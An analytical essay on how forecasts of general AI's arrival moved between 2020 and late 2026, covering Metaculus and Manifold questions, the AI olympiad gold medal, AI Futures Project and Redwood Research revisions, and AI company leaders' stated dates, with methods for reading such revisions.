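Surveys of AI researchers come a year or more apart, so they don't show when opinion moved in between. The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this gap because users can change their forecasts at any time. Anyone can join, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Since 2020, two of the site's questions have tracked when users expect general AI to arrive. Both forecast dates went from decades away to a few years away, then moved later in 2025. By October 2026, both had moved closer again.

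### How many forecasts become one date

For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the coming years instead of naming one year. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Forecasters don't have to update their forecasts, so an old one can still count, with less weight, long after the forecaster has lost interest.

The published date can therefore move even if no forecaster changes their mind. Suppose 100 forecasters with equal weight are each sure of a date, and the dates are spread evenly from 2030 to 2050. The median is 2040. If 20 newcomers join who all expect 2030, and each counts twice as much as an existing member, the median moves to 2036. If instead nobody joins, but the 50 forecasters with the earliest dates re-enter the same dates while the others don't return, the weight of those 50 doubles and the median moves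 to mid-2037.

Old forecasts can also leave probability on dates that have already passed. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the 14-trader market *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* still had 8% on 2024 in May 2025. Its probability for 2025 was 77% on both May 25 and June 7, while the probability in a much busier Manifold market on nearly the same question fell from 69% to 58%.

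According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. They are therefore not a random sample of informed people.

### What would count as general AI

Metaculus first posted the easier of its two questions as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* and later renamed the milestone "weakly general AI". The left column gives the original conditions of the easier question. The harder question is about the "first general AI system", and the Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies its conditions.

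| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad question set (MMLU) |
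| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems (APPS) at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Both questions require a single system to do all the tasks. For the easier question, it must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. Its developers can demonstrate this or credibly state that it can. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The arrival date is the day somebody first described the system and its abilities in public, even if the vote comes much later.

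80,000 Hours thinks the harder definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too lax because it doesn't require long independent projects or original scientific ideas. A system could therefore satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### From decades to years

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
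| 2020 | About 2051 | 2062 |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 |
| End of August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first date for weakly general AI comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which puts the date forecast in July 2023 about 25 years before the one forecast in early 2020. The 2062 date comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* by O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026). They compare it with the date of 2032 forecast in April 2026 and conclude that estimates keep getting closer. Because they compare only those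 two forecasts, they miss that the date moved more than two years later during 2025.

From 2020 to October 2022 the closing ratio was about 9 for weakly general AI and about 10 for the harder milestone. Much of this shift happened quickly. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the forecast date for weakly general AI had been October 2042 about a year earlier. By the end of October 2022 it was 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The crowd thus moved its date before the surveyed AI researchers, who did so only after OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. But the crowd was forecasting easier milestones, which may have made the progress of 2022 seem more relevant.

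Another group of forecasters shared little of this optimism about the same technology. Hadshar reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debate long-term risks for four months in 2022. One question concerned "advanced AI", defined by a two-hour Turing test, broad expertise, programming problems and the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

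| Forecast at the end of October 2022 | Median date |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2040 |
| Tournament experts, advanced AI | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters, advanced AI | 2060 |

The tournament's milestone is harder than the first of these and easier than the second, so Metaculus users would presumably have put it between 2028 and 2040. The tournament's definition left out the robotics, although 80,000 Hours treats it as the same as Metaculus's. The superforecasters' forecast was at least 20 years later. The debate narrowed the spread of their dates by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists, of whom only nine answered this question, grew by 35%. Participants stopped updating their forecasts when the tournament ended, so these dates have no closing ratio.

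### The retreat, and what to compare it with

Between the end of August 2025 and late July 2026, the crowd's forecast date for weakly general AI moved from April 2027 to August 2028. This is a delay of 16 months over 11 months, which gives a closing ratio of −0.5.

Measured AI capability kept rising throughout this period. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. By this measure, the negative ratio did not reflect a slowdown in AI.

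No-news drift explains the retreat better than a slowdown does. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had a lower quartile of January 9, 2026, a median of April 19, 2027 and an upper quartile of June 5, 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between these dates, the crowd gave about a 36% chance of arrival by July 26, 2026. Without an arrival or other news by then, the new median should have been July 2029, the date by which the crowd had originally given a 68% chance of arrival. That would have made the ratio about −1.5. The actual median was August 2028, which made the ratio −0.5. On this reckoning, forecasters had seen mildly good news even though their median date moved later.

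This assumes the forecasters believed their own near-term probabilities. A quarter of the total probability fell before January 9, 2026, just over four months ahead, and some of that may have come from people who entered a forecast in 2022 or 2023 and never returned to update it.

The conditions could also delay the date without any bad news about AI. A laboratory has little commercial reason to test whether its latest model can explore every room of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, and the Loebner competition no longer takes place. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* said he was betting on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus date was October 18, 2025. Forecasters who had been thinking of AI in general may have read the conditions more closely as such dates approached.

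The harder question provides a check on this, since it doesn't involve the game.

| Period | Ratio, weakly general AI | Ratio, first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2022 to end of October 2025 | About 1 | About 3 |
| End of October 2025 to July 2026 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| July to October 2026 | 4.9 | About 9 |

In the nine months to July 2026, the forecast date for the easier milestone moved ten months later, while the date for the harder one moved eight months earlier. General pessimism about AI should have pushed both dates back. Drift and awkward resolution conditions can delay only the easier milestone's date, because much more of its probability lay within those nine months.

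### Doubt and overreaction in 2025

The 2025 retreat was different because the harder date also moved back, from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, links this to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first appeared in late 2024 and did so well in mathematics and programming that many people brought their dates forward. They hoped that training on problems with checkable answers would also make the models good at messier work, such as booking a flight or organizing an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two thirds of the improvement also turned out to come from giving models more time to think. Increasing that time from nothing to a minute is feasible, but there aren't enough chips to keep multiplying it at the same rate.

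Wiblin admits he isn't very confident in this explanation. AI companies have run into diminishing returns several times, and each time they found something else to scale up.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports a similar disappointment. Its author had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, but judged that it had probably been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. He therefore substantially lowered his probability of AGI before 2029.

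Even here, doubt may not be the only reason the forecast date moved later. In December 2024 the crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. Because so much probability was spread thinly over the decades after 2031, the date could have moved a year or more later just because time passed without general AI arriving.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI late, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Rising scores therefore don't prove such a person wrong. In practice, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores.

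The crowd may also have overreacted, first to the reasoning models and then to their limits. The latest forecast suggests that the second overreaction is more likely than the first. On October 26, 2026, Metaculus forecast the first general AI system for November 8, 2030, eight months earlier than it had in January 2025, before the retreat began. If the January 2025 forecast was an overreaction to good news, the latest one goes even further in the same direction.

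The latest median date for weakly general AI, September 3, 2027, is harder to interpret. The lower quartile is September 23, 2026, a month before the reading, so the crowd puts over a quarter of its probability on dates that have already passed. This could be reasonable, since a panel might still decide that a system announced last summer meets the conditions, or it could come from old forecasts that were never updated. If we discard the probability on dates before October 26, the median moves to November 2028, 14 months later than the published date.

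The question also drew more attention. It received 52 comments between the end of October 2025 and June 20, 2026, and another 65 in the next four months, according to the counts displayed in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) and by Metaculus. The number of forecasters rose from about 1,700 to about 1,800. Newcomers' forecasts carry extra weight, so the public figures can't show how much of the recent move came from them and how much from members who changed their minds.

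### Predicting the next revision

No one seems to have published a statistical test of whether revisions to the AGI forecasts are predictable, but Metaculus once asked its users to predict a later forecast. In its question *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 people predicted the AGI date that the site's best forecasters would give on July 1, 2022. The question closed on April 26, so the last predictions were made only nine weeks ahead.

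The crowd's median was May 2035, with half of its probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The answer was June 2030. In forecasting its own site's opinion, the crowd expected too little movement and missed by about five years. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should see a quarter of answers fall below the lower quartile, so a single miss can't establish that the revisions were predictable.

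The later record also gives no simple rule for using past revisions to predict new ones. Extrapolating the trend would have failed for both milestones. By January 2025 the forecast date for the harder one had been getting earlier for four years, but it then slipped by more than two years. The date for the easier one was slipping as of July 2026, then came almost a year closer in three months.

### A milestone that arrived

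The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. By 2020, researchers were trying to build an AI that could win a gold medal there, as Quanta Magazine reported in *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*.

AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast this, and the Forecasting Research Institute later published their probabilities. The figures from 2025 come from saved copies of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* and of pages that link to it.

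| Forecast made | Forecaster | Chance of gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Christiano | 8% |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% |
| October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% |
| October 2022 | Tournament AI experts | 8.6% |
| April 17, 2025 | Manifold | 80% |
| May 25, 2025 | Manifold | 69% |
| June 7, 2025 | Manifold | 58% |
| July 12, 2025 | Manifold | 45% |

The contest took place on July 15 and 16, 2025. A few days earlier, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. On July 19, OpenAI announced that one of its models had done so. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached a gold-medal score, with 35 of the 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

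The crowd got a warning about a year ahead, when Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal result in July 2024. The Manifold market rose by 20 percentage points after an early report, which the outlet retracted, and by another 30 after the announcement. Before 2024 there had been little sign that most forecasters expected gold so soon. A probability that starts at 8% should reach 80% at most one time in ten, and one that starts at 2.3% at most one time in 35. Anyone who held one of those starting probabilities in 2022 and trusted Manifold in April 2025 had either undergone a rare change of mind or been too sceptical at the start.

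In the last revisions before the event, the probability fell from 80% in April to 45% in July, and the milestone was reached within a week. Passing time can't easily explain the fall, because Manifold's market on the 2025 contest alone also fell, from 68% in April to 45% in early June, before any contest had taken place. Movement over the whole series, from 80% down to 45% and up to certainty, comes to 0.34 by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, while uncertainty fell by only 0.16. A single series can easily look like this by chance, but an observer who watched only the latest change would have concluded that a gold medal was becoming less likely.

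Metaculus had dates for two stricter versions of the milestone.

| Forecast made | Publicly available language model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | July 2026 |
| July 4, 2025 | January 10, 2026 | June 21, 2026 |
| August 13, 2025 | – | August 15, 2026 |
| November 19, 2025 | – | August 28, 2026 |

The October 2024 date comes from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, and the dates of July 4 appear beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). In the nine months before the contest, the open-source date moved less than a month earlier, a ratio of about 1.1, which gave little warning. A copy of Metaculus from August shows that the date moved almost two months later after two companies had reached gold. This was reasonable, since neither winning system was open source and the next contest was a year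 away. As a result, the ratio for July 4 to August 13 was −0.4, even though AI first reached gold in those weeks.

### How much one success can prove

The olympiad result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, but only moderately. Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one. Christiano had suggested beforehand that people might reasonably not change their views much, because neither man had thought carefully about the question. He also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests at 4%, and both gold-medal systems failed to solve the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

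A gold medal is also much easier to forecast than general AI. The contest takes place once a year, with published problems and a known scale, so after AI earned a silver medal in 2024, forecasters could tell roughly how much more it had to improve. However, a commenter under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* doubted that the contest measured the right thing, because models may have seen similar problems in training and research mathematics takes different abilities. He put the chance of AI winning gold by 2026 without training on past contest questions at 30–35%.

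People tend to discuss the milestones that were surprising. Researchers had named the olympiad as a goal years in advance, so nobody invented the question afterwards. But it became a standard example of underestimated progress because AI reached gold in 2025, when most forecasters in 2022 thought it wouldn't. If every system had failed that year, few people would now cite the 8% and 16% forecasts.

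AI Forecast Ledger, a site that records prominent public predictions about AI, shows some of what such retelling leaves out. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only the olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failures include Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often forecasts about AI succeed either.

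## AI forecasters and company heads who restate their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project publish both their forecast dates and their reasons for changing them, whereas Metaculus publishes a crowd's date without the reasons for its changes. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and far surpasses human ability within about a year. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that both men have given for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

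| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's date | Lifland's date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

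Whether these dates were getting closer or further away depends on where you start measuring. The ratios below follow the group's convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Period | Kokotajlo's closing ratio | Lifland's closing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record to January 2026 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| November 2020 to January 2026 | 0.9 | – |
| January 2024 to January 2026 | −0.7 | 2.8 |
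| April 2025 to January 2026 | −2.3 | −3.7 |

The third row is the oddest. Kokotajlo and Lifland watched the same AI systems over those two years and wrote a scenario together, yet Kokotajlo's date moved about three and a half years later and Lifland's three and a half years earlier. The gap between their dates shrank from 11 years to four. Since the ratio measures surprise, the same events can move it in opposite directions for an optimist and a sceptic.

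Kokotajlo's largest ratios come from his weakest data. He gave no median in 2018 or early 2020, so the group inferred medians of 2070 and 2050 from the probabilities he gave for 2040, which were 30% and then 40%. A change of ten percentage points therefore became a revision of 20 years. The next revision, another 20 years to 2030, compares a forecast of human-level AI with one of a "point of no return", which is a different event. From December 2022 to January 2025 his date stayed at 2027, a ratio of 1.

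### Evidence, model and definition

A forecaster's date can move because of new evidence about AI, a change in the model that turns evidence into a date, or a change in the milestone itself. Lifland's notes on his own revisions make it possible to distinguish some of these causes. He moved to 2050 in July 2022 after AI did much better than he had expected on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, which is clearly new evidence. His move to 2032 in December 2024 came partly from evidence and partly from the model. AI had scored higher than he would have guessed on a test of research engineering, and early versions of the group's forecasting model had given earlier dates than he expected.

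The slip in 2025 owed more to modelling. Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly after correcting the model, and to 2035 in November, based on intermediate results from a new one. The new model, published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had. The group said better modelling explained more of the change than new evidence did. Kokotajlo's intuition still favored earlier dates, but he mostly went with the model. In the comments on the announcement on AI Futures Project's page, one reader took the new date as a drastic slowdown and said it cost the group some of his trust. Another praised the group for changing its conclusions when the model improved, even though no new data had forced it to. The second reader understood the revision better, because a date that moves several years later when someone rebuilds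 a model is weak evidence about whether AI has slowed down.

About three months after the new model came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again. It defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI so valuable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

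The model behind these dates relied on a measure from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a given reliability. The update gives several reasons for the revision:

- The group added data from newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had kept up the fast trend since 2024.
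- It switched to a new version of METR's measure, whose trend was steeper than the old one's.
- It looked again at older data and, together with the two changes above, this cut its estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double. The estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

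Only the new models are clearly new information about the technology. A new version of a measure can change the measured trend even if no AI system has changed. The lower requirement is a judgment about how test results relate to real work, although a new system prompted it.

The share of the change we assign to faster doubling and to the lower requirement depends partly on the order in which we apply them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the time horizon has to double ten more times to reach three years. This takes 55 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 40 months at four, a saving of 15 months. Lowering the requirement to one year then removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. If we instead lower the requirement first, while each doubling still takes 5.5 months, that step saves almost nine months and the faster doubling saves fewer than 13. The total is 21 months either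 way. The group's actual model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's date moved by roughly a year and a half, but the order affects the shares there too.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Even these small changes give closing ratios of about 2.7 and 2.2, because only four and a half months had passed.

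The forecasters also changed the definition, so that their dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, for example. AI Futures Project admits that it had not been clear about this, and that some of its members were already making that assumption while its supplementary materials implied the opposite. Anyone who had allowed for delays would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI. The update doesn't separate this effect from other reasons for the changed dates.

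### A most likely year set against a median

Newspapers covering the December model reported a much larger delay than had occurred. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian story, reported that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027 and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The scenario has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027, so readers would infer a delay of six or seven years. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

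In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing the scenario. By publication, his median had moved later and 2027 was not the group's median, but it was still close to the single year the whole team considered most likely, or *mode*.

When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the rest to later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, the year her cumulative probability passes 50%. If a reporter cites 2027 in one article and 2030 in the next, her forecast will seem to have moved back three years even though it hasn't changed.

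AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror made a slightly different version of this comparison. They compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is at its median. That date can also differ from the forecaster's median. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. If both stages take their median time, the project takes four years, but the median of the nine equally likely totals is seven years. The website also displayed Lifland's inputs by default, so papers that attributed the result to Kokotajlo were comparing different forecasters as well as different statistics.

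The group accepts some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The mistake has a large effect on the closing ratio. Going from the end of 2027 to 2034 in nine months gives a ratio of about −7 or −8, whereas Kokotajlo's medians give −2.3.

### A revision with its working shown

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, lowered his estimate of the probability of early AGI after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He published probabilities for fixed years and showed how he had reached them. At the start of 2025 he had given a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

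He began with the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which had been about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. The data also fitted a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. He expected about 170 days per doubling from then on. At that rate, AI would need another four years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that roughly a 25% chance.

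He also expected it to take a median of about two years to get from those month-long tasks to fully automated research engineering, and perhaps another three to 18 months before AI could do all of AI research, according to Redwood Research. Together these steps make an arrival before 2029 unlikely. He lowered the probability for the later date less because steady progress also made him more confident that the trend would last.

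If we draw a straight line through his two new probabilities, his median moves to around September 2033, eight months later than before. Almost eight months had passed, so the closing ratio is about 0. The main change, which the median doesn't show, is that he cut the chance of a very early arrival by two fifths. No-news drift can't explain that cut, because he must have given almost no probability to an arrival within those first eight months.

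A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one. Greenblatt shows his working, so readers can check where he went wrong. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he moved back towards expecting faster progress. He had expected the time horizon on programming tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now appeared to be around 20 times as long. This kind of error concerns which tasks AI is good at, so correcting it can bring a forecast date closer even if the overall speed of progress hasn't changed.

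### The revision of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

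*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lifland as saying that his median for this milestone had been around 2030. If we read both dates as mid-year, he revised his forecast by three years in under three months, so the revision was about 14 times the elapsed time. Kokotajlo had previously given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Unlike the earlier revisions, this one follows a direct estimate of speed. The group estimated from METR's figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. To get new dates, the group kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7, and half of these had a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When it also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates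 moved later. This procedure relies on the extreme cases of a model that had just forecast badly, and the group could not yet say with confidence what was wrong with the model. However, the group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR also depends on the company for access. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which may be a weaker guide to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI. There, the length of real research tasks that AI could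 complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has released nothing as detailed, so the two sides are largely relying on data from different companies.

Some of the November revision was probably late. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Thezvi thinks many forecasters were making up for not updating earlier. If so, the ratio of 14 counts some older good news as if it had arrived within the three months.

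The group also measures speed without using anyone's forecast date, by comparing events with the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July a preliminary analysis gave about 75%. The August update gave 70% to 90%, although the group had by then dropped some old predictions from the comparison. Yet the group calculates that the speed-up METR found in November was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind schedule overall while AI's contribution to it is ahead of schedule, so forecast dates can move in opposite directions depending on which measure they are based on.

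### Forecasters who read one another

Prominent forecasters' published reasons show that they influence one another, so when several bring their dates forward in the same month, their revisions are not fully independent evidence. Lifland attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025 after an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him, and he gave the end of 2029 that August after a conversation with Greenblatt.

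The August 2026 update allows an estimate of how much such deference shifts a forecast. In its simplest model, AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as productive today, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would put the date in November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that the true figure was longer, and this gives May 2028. Deference and caution together therefore moved the date in this model about six months later, though his final forecast also drew on other methods.

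Three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' productivity and company revenue, gave almost the same date. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed independently, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his inputs for productivity.

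Averaging forecasts improves reliability less when the forecasters' errors are correlated. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the number above 2. The correlation among people who forecast AI for a living is unknown, but in November a single report, most of which its readers could not see, led many of them to revise their forecasts within days.

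Agreement between two revisions is good evidence of faster progress only to the extent that each forecaster had his own reasons. This isn't an argument against listening to colleagues. Lifland's date would have been further from Kokotajlo's if he had ignored everyone else, but we can't yet say which of the two forecasters that would have helped. Deference also has limits, since their medians for the Automated Coder were still more than two years apart in August.

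### The heads of AI companies

Critics often say that the people who run AI companies always put AGI two or three years away. To test this, we have to compare one speaker's dates for one milestone at a time, because "AGI", "superintelligence" and "powerful AI" mean different things even to the same person.

| Speaker | Milestone | Statement made | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | 2025 |
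| | | December 2024 | End of 2025 |
| | | January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest |
| | | January 2026 | One to two years away at the earliest |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 |
| | | September 2026 | March 2028 |

The charge fits Musk best, though his usual wait is closer to one year. He made the two statements of 2024 on his social network X and the third at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His date did not change during 2024. Between December 2024 and January 2026 the wait fell from 12 months to 11, a ratio of about 0.1, or about −0.8 if we use the later of his two dates. His forecasts of self-driving cars show much the same pattern. Starting the record in May 2022 would add a spurious acceleration, because he wrote then that he would be surprised if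 AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. That is an outer limit and shouldn't be compared with a year he thinks probable.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defined powerful AI as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he kept the definition and thought it could be as little as one to two years away. The ratio could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.9, depending on which month of 2026 he meant in the first essay and which end of "one to two years" we take. Both forecasts also give earliest dates, which can move later simply because the original date has arrived.

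Anthropic itself was more definite, telling the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but argues that it was unlikely to come true and says it would have been better to predict intermediate steps as well. Those predictions would have let outsiders check whether the forecast was on course before the deadline. By December 2026, only a few months of the predicted period remained.

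Altman's date for an automated researcher has not moved in 11 months, which gives a ratio of 1. He described March 2028 as an internal goal that OpenAI might totally fail to meet, so it is a target, and the ratio is weak evidence of what OpenAI expects. He has been much vaguer about superintelligence, writing in September 2024 that it might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is early 2030 and five thousand is mid-2038, so a later statement would have to be very different to count as a revision.

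All three men have a commercial interest in early dates, but their forecasts in recent years have been less over-optimistic than that might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had expected too little progress. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months, which corresponds to overall closing ratios between one third and 1. The rule is based on milestones a few months away and may not hold for AGI.

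### The fifteen-to-twenty-five-year cluster

The suspicion that AI is always the same distance away is much older than these companies. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people tend to expect AI just before the end of their own lives, which was a popular theory at the time.

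A cluster like this is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the entries come from different people, so it doesn't show that anyone kept restating the same wait. A collection of published predictions is also selective in the same way as the quotations about fusion. And if the chance of the technology arriving in any given year stayed constant, forecasters could be justified in giving the same expected wait in every decade.

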